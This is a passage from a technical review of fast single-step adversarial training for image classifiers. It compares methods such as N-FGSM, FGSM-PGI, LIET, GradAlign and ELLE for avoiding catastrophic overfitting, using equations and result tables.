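De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise keeps the loss close to linear, as GradAlign does explicitly. They cite earlier theoretical work in which training with noise acts like a penalty on how quickly a network's output can change. They also plotted the loss of trained networks along the FGSM direction and a random direction, and found it sharply curved after plain FGSM and RS-FGSM training but nearly flat after N-FGSM and GradAlign training. Because these plots compare collapsed networks with healthy ones,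 we can't tell from them whether a nearly linear loss prevented the collapse or is just a feature of networks that haven't collapsed.

*SORA* argues that varied perturbations are harder for a network to adapt to, and its measurements give this explanation some support. For each test image, it collected the perturbations from several epochs and counted how many independent directions explained 90% of the variation. Before any collapse, this number was highest for N-FGSM. But after FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, their numbers rose above N-FGSM's level, so varied perturbations don't always mean that a network has avoided collapse.

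A simple baseline called RandAlpha comes closer to a direct test. It multiplies the RS-FGSM perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1, which varies the size of the changes without extra computation. RandAlpha avoided the collapse at every budget that De Jorge and colleagues tried, but it also shortens the perturbations, so the result fits the shortening explanation equally well. The shorter perturbations also made training less effective. With the larger network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, RandAlpha reached 8.47% robust accuracy, compared with 25.01% for N-FGSM.

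Self-fitting, which He and colleagues proposed a year later, suggests another possible reason. If a collapsing network infers the label from the gradient step, noise larger than the step should make the label harder to infer. N-FGSM's noise has a root mean square of 1.15ε, compared with ε for the step. This explanation is plausible, but the N-FGSM experiments can't confirm it because they didn't measure label information.

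The recovery process that Li and colleagues described seems a less likely explanation, because De Jorge and colleagues looked for hidden collapses throughout a long N-FGSM run and found none. However, some of the collapses Li and colleagues recorded lasted only a few batches, and a curve with one point per epoch could miss collapses that short.

The experiments show the effect of each part of the recipe much more clearly than they show why the recipe works. Controlled ablations tested the noise, the step and the clipping separately, but every explanation rests on a correlation or on an experiment that changed two things at once.

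### Starting from a remembered perturbation

An earlier perturbation might be a better starting point than random noise. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first tracked the share of training attacks that succeeded. In their CIFAR-10 runs, this share dropped sharply around epoch 20 with plain FGSM and epoch 74 with RS-FGSM, and robustness disappeared at the same time. Two-step PGD training showed no such drop in 110 epochs. Two-step PGD is in effect FGSM started from another FGSM step, so they looked for a start of similar quality that needed no extra gradient.

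Their method, FGSM-PGI, reuses stored perturbations, and they tried three versions:

- FGSM-BP starts from the perturbations of the previous batch, which Wong and colleagues had already tried.
- FGSM-EP starts each image from the perturbation it received in the previous epoch.
- FGSM-MEP also keeps a running memory of each image's gradient signs over all previous epochs.

For an image with stored start η and gradient memory m, FGSM-MEP computes

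$$\begin{aligned} g &= \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta_t, y; \theta)\big) \\ m_{t+1} &= \mu\, m_t + g \\ \delta &= \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta_t + \alpha\, g\big] \\ \eta_{t+1} &= \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(m_{t+1})\big] \end{aligned}$$

The network trains on x + δ, and η with index t + 1 is the image's start in the next epoch.

With the published setting of μ = 0.3, however, the memory has no effect. If m starts at zero, its entries never exceed 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.43, in magnitude. The term μm is therefore at most 0.43 in magnitude, too small to reverse the sign of g, whose entries are +1 or −1. The sign of the updated memory therefore equals g, and the next start is δ, as in FGSM-EP, except at pixel values whose gradient is exactly zero. Any other difference between the results of FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP must come from something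 outside these equations, such as the random seed or a detail of the code.

All three versions also add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta, y; \theta) + \lambda\,\big\| f(x+\delta; \theta) - f(x+\eta; \theta) \big\|_2^2$$

Here f is the network's output and λ is 10. The penalty discourages the network from giving different outputs at the start and end of the attack step. This directly counteracts the bent loss of a collapsed network, so the penalty could well prevent collapse even without a remembered start.

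The ablation by Jia and colleagues shows that larger or better-chosen starting noise can do better. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack after the final epoch, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Start | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (RS-FGSM) | 0.00% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 42.08% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 42.84% | 46.83% |
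| Gradient memory (FGSM-MEP) | 43.26% | 49.00% |

At this budget, either a remembered start or the penalty is enough to avoid the collapse. The penalty adds much more robustness, raising the accuracy of the three remembered starts by 4 to 6 points. With the penalty, a start remembered from the previous batch or epoch has almost no advantage over random noise. FGSM-MEP leads by 2.2 points, but nothing in the equations explains why it should differ from FGSM-EP, and the figures have no error bars. The penalized random start had the highest clean accuracy in the right-hand column, at 84.41%, compared with 81.72% for FGSM-MEP. The penalty requires an extra forward pass and lengthened training from 51 to 73 minutes.

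*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* may also use label perturbation. The pseudocode in its supplement lists a maximum label perturbation as an input, but the ablation doesn't vary it.

Jia and colleagues also offer a proof that their perturbations have an expected length of at most ε/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. This bound can't hold for the perturbations used in training. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing just one of them by ε already gives a length 55 times the bound. The proof relies on the assumption that the whole gradient step has a length of at most ε, but a real step changes thousands of pixel values by about that much, so their experiments are better evidence for the method.

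De Jorge and colleagues found that two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs at 14/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 8/255 on SVHN. An adversarial start therefore does not reliably prevent collapse at larger budgets, even when the method recomputes it for each batch.

A system can also generate a start that suits the image instead of storing one. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), one component learns to produce a start for each image based on the classifier's current state, and the classifier trains on the resulting examples.

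### Sharing one start among many images

FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP store a perturbation for every training image, which takes a lot of memory on large datasets. In 2024, Pan, Li and Yao questioned in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* whether these perturbations are specific to their images. Training code randomly shifts and flips each image, so a perturbation stored in one epoch no longer lines up with the image in the next. It can only be useful if it works on many shifted copies. That would make it a universal perturbation, meaning one that fools a network on many different inputs.

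In a test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, perturbations that FGSM and PGD computed for an original image lost much of their effect on shifted and flipped copies. The starting perturbations that FGSM-PGI stored were about as effective on the copies as on the originals.

Pan and colleagues therefore shared the starts among images. Their method, FGSM-UAP, keeps a single perturbation for the whole dataset, one for each class, or a fixed set from which a small two-layer network selects according to the image's features. Training then works as follows:

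1. Select the shared perturbation u for the image and compute the gradient sign g at x + u.
2. Use g to construct the adversarial example, and train on it with the FGSM-PGI penalty, again with λ = 10. The penalty compares the network's outputs at the adversarial example and at x + u.
3. Add g to a running memory of gradient signs, move u by one step in the direction of the memory's sign, and clip u to its permitted size.

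On CIFAR-10, the final networks' accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.45% with one perturbation shared by all 50,000 training images, 48.74% with one per class and 49.19% with a set of 50. Using 30 or 100 perturbations instead of 50 made little difference. FGSM-PGI, which uses a separate perturbation for every image, reached 48.76%. Since one shared perturbation did nearly as well as 50,000 separate ones, the details of the starting perturbation can't matter much.

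This agrees with the FGSM-PGI ablation, in which the penalty accounted for most of the robustness. Every version of FGSM-UAP keeps the penalty, so its results don't show whether a shared start would prevent the collapse on its own. When the penalty is used, a shared start saves nearly all the memory and loses almost no robustness.

The apparent gains on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, need more caution. The largest set of shared perturbations reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack after the last epoch, compared with 15.50% for FGSM-PGI. But the FGSM-PGI figures are identical to those Jia and colleagues had published. Pan and colleagues trained their own networks with weight averaging, which evaluates a moving average of the weights instead of their latest values. Jia and colleagues do not mention weight averaging in their training setup, so it may explain some or all of the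 difference.

### Removing label information from the start

Label information elimination training (LIET) uses the start to counter self-fitting directly. In 2025, *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reported that after a collapse, some perturbations carry label information that transfers between images. Adding one to a different image makes the network more likely to assign the intended label. The paper proposes this as a reason why various chosen starts help, and LIET is designed to keep this information out of the perturbations during training.

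The method works as follows:

1. For each class c, compute an FGSM perturbation on a plain grey image, using c as the label. A grey image has no content of its own, so the result should mostly reflect what the network associates with the label. On CIFAR-10, LIET recomputes these patterns every ten batches.
2. Replace a random share of each pattern's entries with noise.
3. For a training image with label y, add the pattern for y or subtract it, with equal probability, to obtain a start x′.
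4. Compute the gradient at x′ and apply its sign to the original image: δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x′, y; θ)).
5. Train on x + δ, with a penalty on the difference between the network's output probabilities for x and for x + δ.

Adding and subtracting the pattern at random is meant to stop the perturbation from consistently revealing the label. The start affects only where LIET measures the gradient, and the final perturbation changes every pixel value by exactly ε, as in plain FGSM. LIET's success at 8/255 is therefore further evidence that single-step training can avoid the collapse without shorter perturbations.

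The evidence for transferable label information is strong at 16/255 and weak at the usual budget of 8/255. In networks that had collapsed at 16/255, a pattern computed on a mid-grey image dominated the prediction for other images 44% of the time on average, though this varied greatly between seeds. A pattern computed on random noise did so 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. At 8/255, both figures were between 9% and 11%. Label information could still help a network at 8/255 in a form that doesn't transfer between images, which is what the random-label test by He and colleagues measured. Patterns from a grey image would be poorly suited to removing that kind of information.

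Besides the label patterns, LIET uses random noise, the output penalty, weight averaging and a form of label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class. At 16/255 it also stops clipping the perturbation, following N-FGSM. Its ablations support the combined design, but we can't tell from comparisons with other methods how much the label patterns contribute. Jia and colleagues had already prevented the collapse at 8/255 with ordinary random noise and an output penalty.

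These methods differ more at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, LIET reached 25.22% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 22.50%, while FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP reached only 0.11% and 0.03%. Starting from remembered or shared perturbations therefore fails at a budget where N-FGSM's large, unclipped noise still works. LIET was more robust than N-FGSM but had much lower clean accuracy, 52.72% compared with 63.09%. N-FGSM is also simpler, since it needs no stored perturbations and no penalty.

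## Does penalizing misaligned gradients prevent the collapse?

N-FGSM's noise may keep the loss close to linear, but only as a side effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign is designed to do this directly, by penalizing misaligned gradients. With a suitable penalty weight, it prevented the collapse at every perturbation budget they tried, including those where a random start failed. But it is slow, and at the usual perturbation budget, two-step PGD training takes less compute and produces more robust models.

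### How GradAlign works

For an image x with label y, the penalty compares the input gradient at x with the input gradient at x + η, where every entry of the noise η is uniform between −ε and ε:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The penalty is therefore 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Training minimizes the loss on the FGSM example plus the weighted penalty:

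$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y; \theta) + \lambda\,\Omega$$

An example with two pixel values shows what the penalty detects. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and the gradient at x is (3, 4), in arbitrary units of loss per level. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves the image by (8, 8). The table compares two possible gradients at the noisy point. The last two columns show how much the loss would rise if that gradient stayed constant along the whole step.

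| Gradient at x + η | Cosine | Penalty | Rise from the FGSM step | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.04 | 32 + 24 = 56 | 56 |
| (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 | 1 | 32 − 24 = 8 | 56 |

In the first row, FGSM takes the best step. In the second, it misses most of the possible rise in loss because the best step is (8, −8). With λ = 0.2, the penalty adds 0.008 to the training loss in the first row and 0.2 in the second.

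Doubling the gradient (4, 3) to (8, 6) would leave the cosine at 0.96, so the penalty doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. If every gradient in the ball points in the same direction, the loss depends only on how far the image moves in that direction. FGSM moves it as far as the budget allows, so its step is optimal even if the steepness varies. GradAlign can't guarantee that every gradient aligns, since it only reduces the average misalignment at random points. An earlier method called LLR searched for the point where the loss was least linear, but with the search, it took about as much compute as PGD training.

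### Why the penalty is slow

The penalty contains gradients with respect to the pixels, so training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. For example, if the loss is ½w²x², with one pixel x and one weight w, the gradient with respect to x is w²x. Reducing a penalty on that gradient also requires its derivative with respect to w, which is 2wx.

In a deep network, this calculation is called double backpropagation. The software runs a backward pass to get the input gradients and records every operation in that pass. It then backpropagates through both the recorded operations and the original forward pass. Plain FGSM training doesn't need the record because it treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights.

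This extra work makes GradAlign take about three times as long as plain FGSM training. The records also take up memory, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to reduce the batch size in their ImageNet runs from 224 to 180 images in the second stage of training and from 128 to 100 in the third.

### The original experiments

They tested GradAlign in the same CIFAR-10 comparison that showed the limits of the random start, with budgets up to 16/255, and on SVHN with budgets up to 12/255. Training lasted 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, with five seeds per setting and no early stopping. They measured robustness on 1,000 test images using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under this attack.

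| Dataset and budget | RS-FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign | PGD-2 training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.32% / 45.10% | 81.00% / 47.58% | 82.15% / 48.43% | 81.88% / 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 72.18% / 0.00% | 58.46% / 28.88% | 68.65% / 9.92% | 60.28% / 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 95.38% / 0.00% | 92.36% / 42.08% | 92.68% / 47.28% | 91.92% / 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 94.70% / 0.00% | 88.54% / 24.04% | 92.74% / 14.30% | 84.52% / 38.32% |

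GradAlign avoided the collapse throughout, but the other methods worked about as well at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. On SVHN at 12/255, its accuracy was 24.04%, not far above the 18.50% that a classifier would get by always predicting the most common digit.

At 8/255, PGD-2 training produced more robust models than GradAlign on both datasets. It needs three forward-backward passes per batch and FGSM needs two, so it should take about 1.5 times as long as FGSM, while GradAlign takes three times as long. The penalty is more useful at large perturbation budgets, where PGD-2 training collapses in some runs. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 raised robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and from 14.30% to 31.26% on SVHN at 12/255.

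They also ran three harder tests on CIFAR-10:

- **AutoAttack.** GradAlign reached 44.54% at 8/255, compared with 42.80% for RS-FGSM, so its advantage there is not an effect of gradient masking. At 16/255 it reached 20.56%, which is 8 points below its PGD result. They give no AutoAttack figure for PGD-10 training at that budget, so we can't tell whether such a large drop is peculiar to GradAlign.
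- **Longer training.** At 8/255, networks trained for up to 200 epochs did not collapse, although their robustness declined slightly. RS-FGSM, by contrast, had collapsed on a 100-epoch schedule.
- **Very large budgets.** Training didn't collapse at 24/255 or 32/255 either. At 32/255, however, clean accuracy was only 23.07%, so the network was of no practical use.

Plain FGSM didn't collapse on ImageNet, so the results there provide little evidence about whether GradAlign prevents the collapse. GradAlign's robust accuracy was 41.4%, 30.5% and 20.3% at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, each within a percentage point of plain FGSM's.

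### Choosing the penalty weight

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tuned λ at 8/255 and 16/255 and interpolated between the two values on a logarithmic scale. On CIFAR-10, the tuned values were 0.2 and 2, which gives about 0.63 at 12/255. On SVHN, they were 2.5 and 4.

They made this choice using the test sets, which probably raises GradAlign's reported accuracy a little, but that can't explain the difference between collapse and 28.88% at 16/255. In a separate test with three seeds, values of λ from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% at that budget. With a much smaller λ, some or all of the runs collapsed, and robustness declined slowly as λ rose above 2.

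The weight λ needs to suit the dataset. At the same budget of 8/255, λ was more than twelve times as large for SVHN as for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* found no value that worked on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset.

### Does misalignment cause the collapse?

Gradient misalignment does accompany the collapse. In the ResNet-18 run described earlier, alignment and robustness disappeared in the same epoch. *SORA* tracked a similar FGSM run batch by batch and found that alignment began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated.

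Pan found that, within a single run, a moving average of the weights kept its PGD-10 accuracy at 44–46% while the latest weights lost their robustness. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 for the averaged weights but fell to zero for the latest ones. In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' planted-pattern experiments at a budget of 6/255, curvature exploded only in the setting that collapsed.

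These are correlations. GradAlign intervenes by keeping the gradients aligned, which prevents the collapse. But at 8/255, a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient also prevents it, even though that penalty ignores alignment. FGSM training with the length penalty reached 46.69% robust accuracy, less than a point below GradAlign, so GradAlign's success at this budget doesn't prove that alignment is the crucial quantity. At 16/255, the length penalty averaged only 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, and controlling the gradient's direction was much more reliable.

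Gradient alignment alone doesn't make a network robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied the penalty but trained on clean images, robustness hardly improved. A loss can be perfectly linear and still rise steeply enough for a small perturbation to change the predicted label. The penalty keeps the single-step attack effective, and training on the attacked images provides the robustness.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) concludes that strong robustness does not require consistently high gradient alignment. In its comparison of two adversarially trained networks, the mean cosine at the first PGD step was 0.758 for the one trained at a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. This doesn't contradict the case for GradAlign, which is about whether one step is enough for the training attack. An attack with several steps can follow a gradient that changes direction.

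### Random points may miss the curvature that matters

GradAlign measures the gradient at a random nearby point, but the attack moves in a specific direction. *SORA* points out that the loss tends to be highly curved along adversarial directions, so an average over random directions can understate that curvature.

A calculation shows how large the difference could be. When the gradient changes only a little, *SORA* approximates the misalignment caused by a perturbation δ as

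$$1 - \cos \;\approx\; \frac{\big\|(H\delta)_{\perp}\big\|^2}{2\,\|g\|^2}$$

Here g is the gradient at x, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and ⊥ marks the part of Hδ that is perpendicular to g. The same formula applies to GradAlign's noise, with η in place of δ.

Suppose the loss is curved in just one direction, a unit vector u perpendicular to g. The misalignment is then proportional to (u·δ)². For uniform noise, each entry has a mean square of ε²/3, so the average of (u·η)² is also ε²/3, however many pixel values the image has. An FGSM perturbation has length ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. If its cosine with u is c, then (u·δ)² is c²dε². The ratio of the two misalignments is

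$$\frac{c^2 d\,\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2/3} = 3c^2 d$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Even if c is only 0.1, the gradient misalignment is about 92 times as large along the attack as along the noise. A penalty measured at random points would barely reflect the curvature along the attack.

In practice, the choice of point seems to matter much less. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the FGSM example in GradAlign instead of the random point, it also prevented the collapse and gave similar results, although they don't report the figures. Across their experiments, gradient alignment was highly correlated with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which does depend on the attack direction.

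The likely reason is that a collapsing network becomes curved in many directions. The overgrown filter in the four-filter network, for example, amplified ordinary random noise. *SORA* compared alignment at random points with PertAlign, which measures alignment along the attack step. Random points usually gave the higher value, consistent with the objection, but the gap disappeared during the collapse. The objection is therefore right about what GradAlign measures, but there is little sign that this weakens the penalty on CIFAR-10. The penalty could be less effective on a dataset where the curvature stays confined to a few directions.

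### Does the penalty constrain the network too much?

*SORA* also objects that GradAlign flattens the loss in directions an attacker would never use. This could take away flexibility that the network needs to classify clean images.

The original CIFAR-10 results seem to support this at first, since GradAlign's clean accuracy at 8/255 was 3.3 points lower than that of RS-FGSM. But the two methods also used different attacks. GradAlign trained on full FGSM steps, while the random start shortens the perturbation, and weaker training attacks generally leave clean accuracy higher. *SORA*'s own experiments remove this difference by adding GradAlign to RS-FGSM, with λ = 0.2. On the same type of network, the average results over several runs were:

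| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 82.61% | 42.48% |
| RS-FGSM with GradAlign | 82.40% | 42.49% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% |
| PGD-10 training | 79.37% | 46.15% |

With a moderate λ, the penalty doesn't appear to restrict the network much. Adding it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. GradAlign also had higher clean accuracy than SORA or PGD-10 training, though those two methods were more robust. On ImageNet, where plain FGSM already worked, GradAlign left clean accuracy the same or slightly higher at all three budgets.

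The objection has more support at large budgets, which need a larger λ. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, SORA reached 67.66% clean accuracy and 27.12% under PGD-10. In the experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, GradAlign reached 58.46% clean accuracy and 28.88% under a stronger PGD attack. GradAlign's clean accuracy was 9 points lower and its robustness slightly higher, but the figures come from different labs and training runs. PGD-10 training, which does not penalize misaligned gradients, reached 60.28% clean accuracy in the same experiments as GradAlign, so most of the loss may come from training against strong attacks at that budget.

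## Can cheaper penalties on curvature or on the outputs replace gradient alignment?

GradAlign is slow because its penalty contains input gradients, which training has to differentiate a second time. Several faster penalties need only the network's losses or outputs at a few points near each image. One, ELLE, penalizes curvature. Training with it took about a quarter longer than plain FGSM training and prevented catastrophic overfitting at every perturbation budget its developers tried, though it was less reliable in a later benchmark. Penalties on the outputs can beat GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, but most fail at larger budgets.

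### Two forerunners: CURE and LLR

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) showed that a few epochs of adversarial training greatly reduce the curvature of the loss around each image. Curvature brings adversarial examples closer to the image. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at the image and must rise by 1 before the network misclassifies it. If the loss is linear, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. If its second derivative is 4, a distance of 0.5 is enough, since 0.5 + ½ · 4 · 0.5² = 1.

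To test whether low curvature alone makes a network robust, they penalized it directly. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away:

$$\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x+hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))}{\|\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))\|_2}$$

For small h, this is approximately h²‖Hz‖², where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over random directions z would cover all of H, but each direction needs its own backward pass. CURE therefore uses only the FGSM direction, where the curvature tends to be high.

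CURE takes a network that has already been trained normally and trains it for 20 more epochs on clean images with its curvature penalty. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.1% under PGD-100 and 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients. The gradient-based attack reduced accuracy more, which is evidence against gradient masking.

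Local linearity regularization, or LLR, looks for the worst point instead of choosing a direction in advance. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

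If δ* is the perturbation that gives this maximum, LLR trains on

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta^{*\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

The two penalties follow from a bound on how much a perturbation can change the loss. The change is at most γ plus the change that the gradient predicts, so a network is robust when both terms are small.

LLR still needs an attack to find δ*, but a short one can be enough. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images after 7 hours of training. Adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7% after 36 hours on the same hardware. One step was not enough on CIFAR-10, where LLR with only the γ penalty reached 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack when trained with two steps and 1.60% when trained with one. The search for the least linear point can apparently fail in the same way as the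 training attack.

CURE and LLR produced robust networks from clean images, whereas GradAlign hardly helped when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with it on clean images. This is probably partly because GradAlign's cosine ignores how steep the loss is. Qin and colleagues show that, for the usual classification loss, a small γ in LLR also limits the slope if the network gives the correct label a reasonable probability. This loss can't fall below zero, so if it is close to zero and rises steeply in one direction, it has to bend in the opposite direction. However, CURE and LLR both penalize input gradients, so they need double backpropagation, like GradAlign.

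### How ELLE works

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed the gradients from the penalty. Their method, ELLE, uses the fact that a linear function of a mixture of two points equals the same mixture of its values at those points. In the steps below, α is the mixing weight, not the attack's step size:

1. Compute the FGSM example for the image x.
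2. Draw two random points x_a and x_b, each by adding uniform noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value of x.
3. Draw α uniformly between 0 and 1 and form the mixture x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b.
4. Compute the loss at all three points and square the gap:

$$E = \big[\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big]^2$$

5. Update the weights on the FGSM example's loss plus λE.

A short derivation shows what E measures. Let d = x_b − x_a, and suppose that the loss is quadratic with second-derivative matrix H. Along the line from x_a to x_b, the loss is then p + qt + ½rt², where t runs from 0 to 1 and r = dᵀHd. The gap at t = α is

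$$\Big(p + q\alpha + \tfrac12 r\alpha^2\Big) - (1-\alpha)\,p - \alpha\Big(p + q + \tfrac12 r\Big) = -\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d^\top H d$$

The constant and the slope cancel, which leaves only the curvature. The average of α²(1 − α)² over all mixing weights is 1/30, so the average squared gap for a given pair of points is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac1{30}\,(d^\top H d)^2 = \frac{(d^\top H d)^2}{120}$$

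In the one-dimensional example of a collapse, the loss rises from 0.1 at the image to 2.1 at a change of 4 brightness levels, then falls back to 0.1 at the FGSM example, 8 levels away. If ELLE happens to draw the two ends and mix them equally, the gap is 2.1 − 0.1 = 2 and the penalty is its square, 4. The formula gives the same gap, since the second derivative is −¼, dᵀHd is −¼ · 8² = −16, and −½ · ¼ · (−16) = 2.

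Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove the same relationship, up to a third-order error, for a loss that is three times differentiable. Most image classifiers have kinks where a second derivative doesn't exist, but ELLE can still detect them because it compares losses at points a finite distance apart.

ELLE avoids double backpropagation because E contains three losses and no input gradients, so one ordinary backward pass gives E's derivative with respect to the weights. Estimating GradAlign's two gradients from differences in the loss would also avoid double backpropagation, but would take 6,146 loss evaluations for each CIFAR-10 image.

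In their 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM training took 5.06 minutes, ELLE 6.29 and GradAlign 15.89. ELLE's three extra points per image also need memory. They should more than double the computation, so the small increase in time probably depends on the graphics card having spare capacity.

Like GradAlign, ELLE can miss the curvature along the attack because it samples random points. Using the FGSM example as one of the two points reduces this problem and saves one forward pass. This variant also prevented the collapse, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues constructed a nonlinear function for which its penalty is zero.

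*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) had earlier derived another single-step penalty from the error of the linear approximation and combined it with a scaled attack step.

### Turning the penalty on only when needed

Early in training, a plain FGSM network had about ten times the squared gap of an ELLE network but had not collapsed. A constant penalty is therefore unnecessary in those epochs. The adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with λ = 0 and records E for every batch. If E is more than two standard deviations above the mean of its earlier values, λ jumps to its maximum. Otherwise, λ shrinks by 1% per batch, which halves it in about 69 batches.

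On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.78% to 44.32%. The penalty switched on more often at larger budgets and less often when ELLE-A was combined with N-FGSM's noise. This suggests that the noise helps keep the loss linear but doesn't do so completely.

### Large budgets and long schedules

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested ELLE at budgets up to 26/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 12/255 on SVHN. The table shows average AutoAttack accuracy over three seeds.

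| Dataset and budget | GradAlign | N-FGSM | ELLE | ELLE-A | N-FGSM with ELLE-A | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.66% | 44.81% | 42.78% | 44.32% | 45.05% | 46.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 17.46% | 20.59% | 18.28% | 18.03% | 20.48% | 24.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 10.00% | 10.96% | 11.71% | 12.25% | 12.03% | 14.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 13.67% | 21.45% | 20.01% | 21.04% | 21.26% | 22.05% |
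| CIFAR-100, 26/255 | 1.00% | 1.17% | 3.64% | 2.87% | 4.37% | 6.09% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 21.20% | 21.18% | 22.20% | 19.97% | 26.35% | 32.98% |

ELLE and ELLE-A never collapsed, but they were less robust than N-FGSM at 8/255 and 16/255. At 26/255 on CIFAR-10, no single-step method did much better than the 10% accuracy of giving every image the same label. The clearest gain came from combining ELLE-A with N-FGSM on SVHN at 12/255, which raised accuracy by 5 points. But the combination can lower robustness where N-FGSM already works. On ImageNet at 2/255, it reduced accuracy under PGD from 44.54% to 42.20%.

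ELLE was easier to tune than GradAlign. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 5,000 worked at every budget, while some collapses still occurred at 1,000. One reason may be that, for fixed curvature, E grows with the fourth power of the budget, so the penalty strengthens automatically. GradAlign at 26/255 worked with only one of the seven weights tested. With a weight of 8, the network gave almost the same output for every image, yet the measured misalignment rose towards 1, while ELLE's gap correctly fell towards zero. The misalignment rose because a nearly constant loss has tiny gradients whose directions are mostly noise, and the cosine does not depend on their size.

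The difference between ELLE and N-FGSM was larger with longer training. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 for a wide network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

With the smaller 18-layer network, N-FGSM collapsed on this schedule at 18/255 and above on CIFAR-10, and at 8/255 and above on SVHN. ELLE didn't collapse on either dataset. In 1,000-epoch runs at 18/255 and above, N-FGSM's robustness repeatedly disappeared and returned within a few epochs, much like what Li and colleagues had seen with RS-FGSM. ELLE showed only the gradual decline of robust overfitting.

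Most of ELLE's robustness, like GradAlign's, comes from training on attacked images. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE reached 32.17% accuracy under PGD-20 when trained on FGSM examples, but 5.07% when trained on clean images with the same penalty.

Pan reports much less favourable benchmark results for ELLE in 100-epoch training at 8/255. ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points across seeds, so at least one run must have lost most of its robustness. GradAlign averaged 47.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.62 points. ELLE possibly did worse because its penalty depends on the scale of the loss, unlike the cosine similarity that GradAlign uses. The benchmark uses strong label smoothing, which changes the loss, so ELLE's published penalty weight may no longer be suitable.

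### Penalizing the change in the outputs: GAT and NuAT

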